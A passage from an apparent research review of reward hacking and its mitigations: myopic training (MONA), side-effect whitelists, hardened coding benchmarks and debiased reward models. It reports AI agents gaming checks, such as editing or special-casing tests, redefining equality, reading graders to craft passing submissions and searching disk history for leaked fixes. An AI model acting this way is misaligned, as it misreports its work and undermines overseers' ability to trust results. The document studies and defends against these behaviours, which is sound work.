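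MONA could have achieved this by keeping the agent from ever trying the hack. The *MONA* paper tested this possibility by starting training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch, with similar results in all three runs. This is good evidence that the short horizon changes what training reinforces, not only what the agent explores.

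However, the approval in these runs was unrealistically good. The researchers computed the best policy under the true reward and used its expected future reward as the approval, but designers who could do this would have little need for a proxy.

### A learned overseer

Heath replaced this ideal overseer with a learned one, made up of two simple classifiers that took the time, the state of the grid and the agent's action as input. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them.

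The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval. In the other episodes, it presumably failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Most settings also had only one random seed.

We can therefore conclude little about MONA from the absence of hacking, because an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two. Heath acknowledges that longer training could bring back the skill, the hack or both. This overseer also limits the test of MONA, which is meant to work even when nobody can recognize the hack. One of Heath's classifiers learned specifically to predict hacking, so its designer had to know what hacking looked like.

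### When approval depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, with five seeds per method, the loan decisions of ordinarily trained agents depended on applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while those of MONA agents did not.

*MONA* then changed only the source of the approval in this task. A frozen model finished the task after the agent's first step, and the quality of its decision served as the approval for that step, replacing a language model's rating. The agent still optimized one step at a time, and it could not coordinate with its future self because a different model took the second step. Multi-step hacking returned anyway, and nationality again affected the decisions.

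The test-writing task shows why this can happen. Suppose a frozen model writes the code, and the agent's approval is the share of tests that this code passes. Trivial tests now earn more approval than varied ones because the code passes more of them. The horizon is still one step, but the approval for that step now includes the later reward. In the causal diagram, a path again runs from the action through later states to something the agent maximizes. As in decoupled approval, a separate policy handles part of the process, but here the agent's action still affects the outcome that determines its rating.

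The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies them to the coding agent.

| How the overseer rates an edit | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the edit would help the overseer finish the task | Only edits the overseer would know how to use |
| Predicts how useful the edit will be if the agent continues | Edits that look useful but are not |
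| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Loosened tests, if traders foresee that they will pass and nobody says why |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and scores the result | Edits that nudge the overseer into exploiting a loosened test unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Almost any hack that the simulation allows |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Everything it could gain from under ordinary training |

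The main experiments used the approach in the second row. In each lower row, the overseer relies less on judgement and more on results, so the agent can learn strategies the overseer would not have thought of, including bad ones. Checking ratings against actual outcomes is the natural way to improve them, but it can undo the protection MONA provides.

The team also reports inconclusive results from a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

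### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. According to the post announcing *MONA*, the agent in the test-writing task sometimes special-cased its own tests with a long chain of "if" statements. This was not the best strategy, because the reward penalized long programs.

That penalty was 0.002 per character. Suppose hard-coding ten answers takes 400 characters and an honest solution takes 100. The hard-coded program passes every test but loses 0.8 for its length, leaving 0.2. The honest program loses only 0.2, so it scores higher if it passes more than 40% of the tests. Without the penalty, the honest program could at best tie. The short horizon did not contribute to this protection.

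MONA may even increase the incentive to hard-code answers. Almost any code can pass ten trivial tests, so an agent has more to gain from copying out the answers when it has written ten demanding ones. Part of the problem then moves from the choice of tests into the code. MONA's solutions still did better on the held-out tests in the experiment, but the same agent might have behaved differently with a different length penalty.

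Farquhar, Lindner and Shah reply that single-step hacks are easier to deal with. One action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation than a long sequence, and is less likely to lead to situations no human has seen before. Designers can also choose steps small enough that none can do much harm. The three researchers expect a single-step hack to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour.

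This seems right for the coding agent as long as each step is small. A reviewer can spot a chain of hard-coded answers in a short function more easily than a weakness that an agent introduced in one edit and exploited twenty edits later. But the argument depends on designers making each step small enough to judge accurately, because a single patch of several thousand lines can contain a whole plan. *MONA* predicts that this requirement will become a strong constraint for very capable systems.

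*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by coding agents as a gap in percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks where it had over 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps. The benchmark varied program size rather than the training horizon, so it does not test MONA, but it suggests that rating a large program as a single step would leave many opportunities for hacking.

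Very small steps are laborious to oversee because someone has to rate every one. In the discussion of *MONA*, one of the researchers suggested that an agent operating a computer could take perhaps a hundred basic actions, such as clicks, between ratings. The same researcher would let the overseer see the immediate result of each step to avoid simple mistakes, which relaxes the ban on observing outcomes by only one step.

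### Selection that brings back a long horizon

A short horizon in the training update does not help if developers select agents by their long-term results. The news simulation described earlier showed this for recommendations, and Krueger and colleagues also isolated the effect in a much simpler test.

Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should always defect. Cooperation would show that it was responding to future reward. Simple learning algorithms passed the test, but adding population-based training led to high rates of failure. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed too.

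Developers who use MONA could easily recreate this problem without noticing. Suppose they train twenty coding agents one step at a time and keep the three whose finished projects pass the most tests. If one agent happens to write easier tests, this selection favours it because its project then passes more of them, an effect that MONA's updates leave out.

### Objections to myopic training

Critics of myopic training argue that it requires too much of the overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers only have to recognize a good outcome, and training reinforces the actions that led to it. A program can check who won a game of Go, but rating every move in advance requires a very strong player. *MONA* largely accepts this criticism. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts at first took for a blunder, and the paper says such a move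 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

A MONA agent can provably outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert, because it picks the best action at each step instead of copying the expert's choice. If the approval equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good policy.

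However, these results concern whatever reward the environment gives, which may be a proxy. In the grid, the policy with the highest proxy reward blocks the camera, so an overseer who forecast the proxy reward perfectly would teach the agent to block the camera. The protection depends on the overseer forecasting what the designers want rather than the proxy reward.

A more fundamental objection is that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted agents. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, one can define the reward

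$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An ordinary agent trained on $R$ adds the discounted value of the next state, which cancels the subtracted term and leaves $M(s,a)$. Its best actions are therefore exactly those of a myopic agent trained on $M$. If the approval reflects long-term consequences, the agent may have to reason about those consequences to predict it, and such an agent could make long plans.

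This is correct, but the horizon still matters. Suppose an overseer mistakenly adds 10 to the rating of every action in one unusual state. A myopic agent in that state ranks its actions as before, and the error gives it no reason to go there. An ordinary agent trained on the same ratings learns to seek out the state. The formula would remove this incentive by penalizing the agent for entering the state, but ordinary training would then just reproduce the myopic result in a roundabout way. The test-writing experiment gave both methods the same rewards, as developers probably would, and the horizon made a large difference.

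The objection that overseers can still be manipulated is harder to answer. To rate the first edit in a long project, an overseer has to imagine the finished program. If the forecast is detailed enough to include a misleading demonstration at the end, it may mislead the overseer at the start, but with a vaguer forecast the overseer may miss edits whose value depends on details. The experiment with the frozen model supports this objection, since approval that followed real outcomes closely also rewarded the hack. However, an overseer can often see that a reproduction script will help without predicting the final patch, and noisy approval was enough for good results in the grid.

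Critics have also doubted that agents would stumble on ways to tamper with their training. If they are right, protection against tampering is less valuable. Their doubt is plausible for the training code, but less so for files the agent edits as part of its work, since some of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained learned to hack without seeing any examples.

### How MONA differs from ordinary RLHF

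Ordinary RLHF for a chatbot is already close to MONA. Each episode is a single answer, so the chatbot has little incentive to learn multi-step hacks. It also shares MONA's main weakness, which is that it doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as telling users what they want to hear.

The difference matters for agents that act over many steps and earn rewards from their environment. MONA can use such rewards, such as a reward for code that runs, as long as they arrive within the horizon. Designers can also lengthen the horizon to a few steps and add approval at the end, which gives a range of methods between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning. Beyond one step, the interactions become harder to predict, because later rewards shape the agent's later actions, and those actions affect the value of earlier ones.

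In 2025, *MONA* did not recommend its method for the systems of the time. It advised developers to improve their monitoring first, since they could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious damage. It made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all, because ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

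## Experiments that limit what an agent may change in its environment

With a short horizon, a coding agent can still edit its tests, but it is no longer rewarded for building a plan around the edit. Designers can also remove the ability to make the edit by whitelisting what the agent may change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs support such limits, but they assume that designers can list and measure everything the reward omits. In experiments with simulated robots and coding agents, designers start with less complete knowledge.

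### A robot that asks before changing anything

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones, such as a priceless vase. The user has said nothing about the remaining features, called unknown, so the robot treats them as locked until the user permits a change.

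The robot plans by choosing discounted visit counts $x(s,a)$, the same quantities that Skalse and colleagues use in their proofs. It solves

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{with}\quad x(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever } s \text{ alters a locked or unknown feature.}$$

Another constraint ensures that some real policy could produce the counts. The reward does not change, and the whitelist only removes states from the plan.

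Suppose a household robot can reach the switch by four routes:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the clean carpet | Carpet | 8 |
| Through an inner door, pushing a box aside | Door, box | 10 |
| Through the inner door, around the boxes | Door | 14 |
| The long way round | None | 20 |

Without asking, the robot has to take the 20-step route. If it may ask about one feature, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the user says no and the robot takes the 20-step route when asking about the door could have opened a 14-step route, so it loses 6 steps. If it asked about the door instead, it could miss the 8-step route and lose 12 steps. If it may ask about two features, it should choose the carpet and the door, which limits the loss to 4 steps. It never needs to ask about a second box in a corner, because no good route would move it.

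Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds the question with the smallest worst-case loss. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, it matched an exhaustive search and took much less time. A greedy method, which built its question step by step and never reconsidered earlier choices, often did as well but fell behind when the robot had many relevant features to choose between. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up, covers robots that start without a route they know is safe. These robots try to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

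These simulations compare questions rather than test whether the whitelist prevents harm, which the planner guarantees by construction. That guarantee assumes that the robot knows exactly how its actions affect every feature and that the list of features is complete. For example, if no feature records where the cat is, the robot can let the cat out without breaking any rule.

### Permitted changes and preserved options

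The planner also rules out any state in which a locked feature has changed, whoever changed it. This makes no difference in a room where only the robot moves, but in a home with children, the robot would have to stop a child from moving a locked box to satisfy the rule.

Alexander Turner proposed a different whitelist, one of permitted changes between kinds of object. It might allow a dirty plate to become a clean plate, but penalize the agent when a vase becomes shards. Designers don't have to classify every plate and vase separately. But if the whitelist also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, the agent has a reason to interfere with them, a problem researchers call clinginess.

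Turner later helped to develop attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs no list. AUP penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. If there are $n$ auxiliary reward functions, the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in its current state becomes

$$r(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|V_i(a) - V_i(\text{wait})\big|.$$

Here $r(a)$ is the ordinary reward, $V_i(a)$ is the most auxiliary reward $i$ the agent could expect to earn after action $a$, "wait" means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $V_i$ for a single auxiliary reward is 5 while a vase is intact and 2 once it breaks, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Breaking the vase then brings a penalty of 0.3. If the vase is about to fall anyway, waiting also leads to a value of 2, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it fall. Catching it would bring a penalty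 of 0.3, because the absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses. AUP therefore avoids clinginess here, but it also discourages a helpful rescue.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced as a benchmark for research on side effects. The agent moves through a large grid of cells that come to life or die depending on their neighbours. It earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, but the agent can easily destroy them. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from those that would have existed without the agent.

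The researchers used a single auxiliary reward with no connection to green cells. To create it, they let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, which served as the reward. They compared AUP with ordinary PPO training and with a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward | Penalty on any change |
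|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Above PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | Below PPO's | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

In the three static tasks, the penalty on any change protected green cells at least reasonably well, because the agent caused almost all the changes. When other cells appeared at random, the agent under this penalty mostly wandered. AUP still worked in that setting, but it never eliminated side effects and in one task removed only a quarter of them. The strength of its penalty, $\lambda$, also had to be set carefully, because the agent became more cautious at $\lambda = 0.5$ and stopped moving at higher values.

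These results probably overstate AUP's performance a little, because Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though AUP still beat PPO. SafeLife also measures only accidental damage, because its agents gain no reward from destroying green cells. A coding agent, however, gains directly from changing a test.

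### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studied an agent that does gain from an unwanted change. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A sensor supplies the proxy reward by counting cells that do not look dirty. The true reward counts pieces of dirt that reach the bin. The robot can raise the sensor's count by covering dirt with a rug or picking it up and never delivering it.

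Osei's constrained agent loses 2 points each time it covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The table compares its final behaviour with that of an agent trained on the sensor alone.

| | Sensor reward only | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt covered | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The sensor count is the same in both columns, so a designer who saw only the proxy would have missed the improvement. The constrained agent still hacked to some extent. Osei counts one unit of cost each time the robot covers dirt or finishes an episode with dirt undelivered. The constrained agent had a cost of one without covering any dirt, so it must have ended the episode holding a piece. Osei nevertheless describes its behaviour as free of abandonment.

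That inference relies on an identity that holds exactly in this grid. Every piece of dirt that raises the sensor count ends up delivered, covered or abandoned, so

$$\text{gain in sensor count} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

For the constrained agent, the identity is 3 = 2 + 1. If a designer blocked actions to cap the cost at $K$, the robot would have to deliver at least the sensor gain minus $K$. Osei proves this bound but trained only with the penalty, not with blocked actions. The identity requires a list of every way to fool the sensor, which designers of larger systems can rarely produce.

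Osei supplemented the penalty by drawing half of each training batch for the constrained agent from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, later experience overwrote the demonstrations, and true performance fell back towards that of the unconstrained agent even though the penalty was still in place. Closing the dishonest routes therefore seems not to have been enough to teach the agent the honest one, which requires a long sequence of correct moves. The experiment used only one room layout, so it cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere.

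### Tests that no honest solution can pass

The obvious whitelist for a coding agent lets it edit the solution but not the tests. *From Rebound to Remedy* notes that restricting permissions is usually simpler than intervening inside the model. Measuring the benefit is harder, because an agent that passes the tests may have done so without cheating.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the task. In one problem, a function should return 2 for a certain input, but they changed the test to require 3. Any program that passes must violate the written task, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. They made a "one-off" version of each task by changing one expected value, and a "conflicting" version by adding a test that contradicts an existing one. The main set has 349 tasks of each type, adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of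 real bugs in open-source projects.

*ImpossibleBench* instructed models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. On the one-off tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the models' access to the tests:

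| Access | Cheating | Success on the original, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | The rates above | High, averaging 83% across models |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for Opus 4.1 | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

In the read-only condition, the researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so a model gained nothing by editing them.

Read-only access stops only one of the four cheating methods they found:

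| Method | Example | Does it survive read-only access? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion that it could not satisfy | No |
| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 swapped in a hard-coded answer when a test asked for a particular attribute | Yes |
| Redefining equality | GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any string | Yes |
| Remembering earlier calls | Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted calls and answered the second one differently | Yes |

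How much read-only tests help depends on how a model tends to cheat. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on conflicting tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. If models didn't switch methods in response, read-only access would cut Opus 4.1's cheating rate from 50% to about 10% at most, but would leave GPT-5's above roughly 23%. These are rough estimates because the shares for each method combine two experimental set-ups.

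Models may also change how they cheat. Suppose a model cheats on 54 of 100 tasks, 50 times by editing tests and 4 times by special-casing. With read-only tests, it special-cases 20. The limit has prevented 34 cheats and moved 16 from test editing to special-casing, but the total shows only the drop from 54 to 20. If the model had special-cased the same tasks under both conditions, no cheating would have moved.

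Hiding the tests blocks nearly all of these methods, since each one requires knowing what the tests expect. Most of the few remaining passes came from solutions written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on solvable tasks, but the real loss of skill is probably smaller than the drop in score. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI describes a test that imports a function by a name the task never mentions, so a correct solution can fail unless the model guesses the name or sees the test. Zhong and colleagues also examined suspicious solutions to the original tasks by hand and found that some of the passes with visible tests were cheats.

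Measures other than permissions also helped. When models could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. On a set of shorter programming problems, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. These measures make cheating less likely but still possible, so they may fail with a model that responds differently to instructions.

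### Counting hacks before and after hardening

Real tasks usually have an honest solution, so cheating rates on impossible tasks probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on solvable tasks in data analysis, log searches and program optimization. The ordinary environment kept grading scripts and related files where the agent could reach them, as many public benchmarks do. A hardened version closed several routes to unearned reward at once by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, checking individual steps and randomizing intermediate outputs.

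| Environment | Runs with a hack | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

The difference in tasks solved could easily be due to chance. Protecting the grading alone removed 41.5% of hacks and restricting file access alone removed 36.9%, compared with 87.7% for all the measures together.

One task shows that removing a shortcut can lead an agent to do the work as intended. The agent has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 instead found a file containing the answers and copied them, which took two calls. When Thaman removed that file, o3 searched the log properly.

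The results also show little sign that hacking moved elsewhere. The six categories of hacking that Thaman's detector covers, including special-casing, together account for only 0.8% of runs after hardening. The detector's rules could still miss a completely new kind of hack. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found none, but a sample that small could miss new hacks if they are rare.

Low hacking rates on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones. When Thaman made honest solutions harder and left the available hacks unchanged, o3's hacking rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. The results probably differ because Zhong and colleagues' tasks had no honest solution at any difficulty, and more complicated programs are harder to cheat on, whereas Thaman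 made only the honest solutions harder.

### Attackers who can read the grader

Thaman never asked the models to cheat, but Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, to find out which hacks remained possible. They used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They first moved grading into a separate sandbox and copied only the agent's output files into it. A single model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then alternated between searching for hacks and closing them, either by repairing the grader or by narrowing the list of files that could be copied.

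The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs. Each figure is a share of attempts.

| | Original | Separate grader | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when asked to solve the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Hacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hacks with hints from known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Hacks after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

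A separate grader stopped most of the known exploits, but barely hindered an attacker that could read its code. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the success rate of such attacks rose from 82.4% to 89.9% after the separation, then fell to 49.3% after repairs. The agent could no longer edit the grader, so it submitted files that the grader would accept.

In one task, the separate sandbox still received the agent's whole working folder, so tests the agent had written could replace the genuine ones. The fix passed only the solution file to the sandbox and added tests that the agent could not supply. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a training environment, says more generally that isolation limits what a submission can do while it runs, but not what it contains.

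Blocking write access to the reward file prevents tampering, but grading the content of a submission requires better checks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, rebuilds the agent's program from source under an account that cannot write to the reward file. One of its tasks is to calculate the layout of web pages. A program could get most elements' display type right by always giving the most common answer, so the grader gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. When the grader is a language model, a submission can also contain text meant to influence it. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, has its grader ignore any instructions left in the workspace.

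Stricter checks can also reject honest work. Zeng and colleagues compared their repeated repairs with a single repair based on up to 15 recorded attacks. Without safeguards for honest solutions, the single repair reduced the success rate of informed hacks by Opus 5 to 72.5%, but the success rate of honest attempts fell to 83.0%. With safeguards, the honest success rate stayed at 93.8%, but informed hacks succeeded 83.3% of the time. Repeated repairs blocked more hacks than either version and lowered the honest success rate by only about two percentage points compared with the original tasks.

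### What an agent does when the route is closed

An agent may keep looking for a hack even when none is available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code that might contain the fix. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Models typically began honestly, then searched the project's history, its deleted data and finally the rest of the disk.

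There was no answer to find, so a count of successful hacks would have shown none. Some of the behaviour Gui counts may be innocent. The most serious category includes listing the installed software libraries, which programmers do for ordinary reasons. But searching deleted project data for a finished fix is hard to explain as ordinary work. Such searches suggest that hardening can remove a hack without removing the tendency behind it, which matters because agents have also worked around restrictions in real use.

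Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment cannot confirm that because it tested only finished models, as did the experiments by Zhong, Thaman, Zeng and their colleagues. These experiments can show which hacks a restriction prevents in an existing model and how many fewer tasks the model solves, but not what a model would learn over thousands of training steps in the hardened environment. Ward and colleagues' monitor stopped one hack in training while another became common, and a read-only test file could allow a similar shift towards special-casing. Testing this would require training matched models with and without write access, and counting each kind of hack as training continues.

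## Experiments that limit which features the reward can read

A chatbot's reward usually comes from a reward model that predicts people's preferences, not from test files that designers could protect. The chatbot can raise its score just by changing how it writes. Designers can limit which features of an answer affect the reward so that, for example, an answer doesn't score higher just for being longer.

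### Why reward models favour long answers

People tend to choose the longer of two answers. They did so 66% of the time in the test data used in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have agreed with them that often. An ordinary reward model agreed with them only 70.1% of the time. Its agreement was 86.8% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% where they preferred the shorter one.

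People may prefer longer answers because they want detail, but their choices don't distinguish a preference for detail from a preference for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain that many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, no matter how many comparisons designers collect. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reward models turn a mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds that reward models often give higher rewards to numbered lists and tables too.

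The policy then exaggerates the preference. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for every 100 extra words, whatever they contain, and training uses a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. Because the best policy weights answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$, padding an answer with 100 words makes it about 20 times as likely relative to the original, and 200 words makes it about 400 times as likely.

### A separate output for length

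Chen and colleagues' reward model, ODIN, has two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. Their sum has to predict which answer people chose, as in an ordinary reward model. An additional loss pushes everything related to length into one output:

$$\left|\rho(r^Q, L)\right| - \rho(r^L, L).$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing this loss makes $r^L$ correlate with length and $r^Q$ uncorrelated with it. Another term keeps the two outputs' weights perpendicular, so that the outputs draw on different internal features. The designers then discard $r^L$ and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

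Chen and colleagues built both the reward model and the policy from Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot. With ODIN, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the original chatbot's. At any average length of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even when those also used length penalties and capped rewards. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

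However, the accuracy figures suggest that $r^Q$ still favoured long answers. It agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer and on 45.4% of the others, so it picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. The correlation can still be near zero because Chen and colleagues calculated it across answers to different prompts, whereas the policy is affected by how the reward ranks answers to the same prompt.

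They tracked only one stylistic feature, length, and left other kinds of hacking to future work. Their results therefore cannot show whether the policy made up for lost length by using more lists or sounding more certain.

### Squeezing the answer through a bottleneck

To use ODIN, designers have to name the feature they want to remove. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to avoid this by compressing each answer into a code before scoring it. Let $X$ be the answers, $S$ the code and $Y$ people's choice. The reward model maximizes

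$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours codes that predict people's choices. The second charges for any other information about the answers, at a price set by $\lambda$. In practice, the network turns each answer into a bell-shaped distribution of codes, scores a random sample from it, and pays a penalty for departing from a fixed standard distribution.

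In simulations that used a larger reward model as the true reward, training against an ordinary reward model eventually lowered the true reward while the proxy reward kept rising. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising. Miao and colleagues also trained Vicuna-7B using real human comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the answers. On requests for help, GPT-4 rated the InfoRM policy's answer better than the ordinary policy's in 54.5% of cases and worse in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. When the ordinary policy was trained with a KL penalty, InfoRM's answer was rated better in 49.0% of cases and worse in 19.5%.

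The improvement is substantial, but nothing in the objective specifically removes length. The objective removes information that does not help predict people's choices, and length does help predict them. A tight bottleneck might even discard subtler signs of quality before it discards length, since length takes very little information to encode.

Miao and colleagues looked for several kinds of hacking by asking GPT-4 to flag answers that were excessively cautious, ignored the user's request or repeated meaningless text. Most flagged answers had codes far from those of the original chatbot's answers, and the InfoRM policy produced far fewer such outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found the same separation using a standard measure of distance. Any change that raises this reward must also change the code, so watching for outliers can catch hacks that nobody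 listed. Outlier detection does not identify which feature increased, and it can miss hacked answers whose codes stay within the usual range.

### Splitting a learned reward into clean and hacking parts

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a model that has already been through RLHF and try to repair it. Their method has three stages:

1. Recover the reward. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with several from the model before RLHF, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. Its score estimates what RLHF rewarded.
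2. Split the reward into features. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few recognisable features, turns the score into $\sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$. Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer, $\omega_i$ is the reward it earns and $c$ is a constant.
3. Flag the suspicious features. A feature counts as hacking if it adds reward on known hacks and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. The flagged features make up $R_{\text{hack}}$, and the others make up $R_{\text{clean}}$.

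For length, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. A policy that loses its reward for one of these could therefore switch to another without its answers getting any shorter.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained Llama-2-7B in four ways. The table compares these methods with ordinary training on the proxy, again using a stand-in for the true reward.

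| Retraining | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Answers both longer and worse than alternatives | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training on the proxy) | 3.52 | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% |
| Maximize $R_{\text{clean}}$ | 4.21 | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% |
| Maximize $R_{\text{clean}} - \eta R_{\text{hack}}$ | 4.38 | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% |
| Maximize $R_{\text{clean}}$ with a cap on average $R_{\text{hack}}$ | 4.35 | 0.45 | 15% | 8.8% |
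| Sample several answers and imitate the best under the penalized reward | 4.12 | 0.71 | 24% | 11.5% |

All four beat InfoRM, which reached a true reward of 3.95 and refused 14.5% of harmless requests. Penalizing or capping the hacking features worked better than ignoring them, probably because retraining starts from a model that already hacks. Ignoring the features stops training from reinforcing the hacking but does little to remove it, and the KL penalty in this method keeps the policy close to the hacking model.

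The penalty reduced the gap between proxy and true reward by 78%, and true reward rose. Because that gap covers every kind of hack, any new hacks in this test were too small to cancel the benefit. The remaining gap of 0.41 could come from the old features or from new ones, and Beigi and colleagues did not measure the two separately. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so designers must already know what the hacking looks like.

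### When the removed feature was useful

A narrower reward contains fewer errors for a policy to exploit, but it may also lose information that would have revealed an exploit. If the coding agent's reward ignores comments, the agent can't raise its reward by falsely commenting that its code is correct. However, a comment admitting that the code special-cases the tests won't lower the reward either.

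In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found evidence in five reward models that limiting the features a reward can read both reduces reward hacking and moves it elsewhere. Their method averages a reward model's internal activity over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracts the average over answers without it. It then deletes the resulting direction from the activity before the model computes its score.

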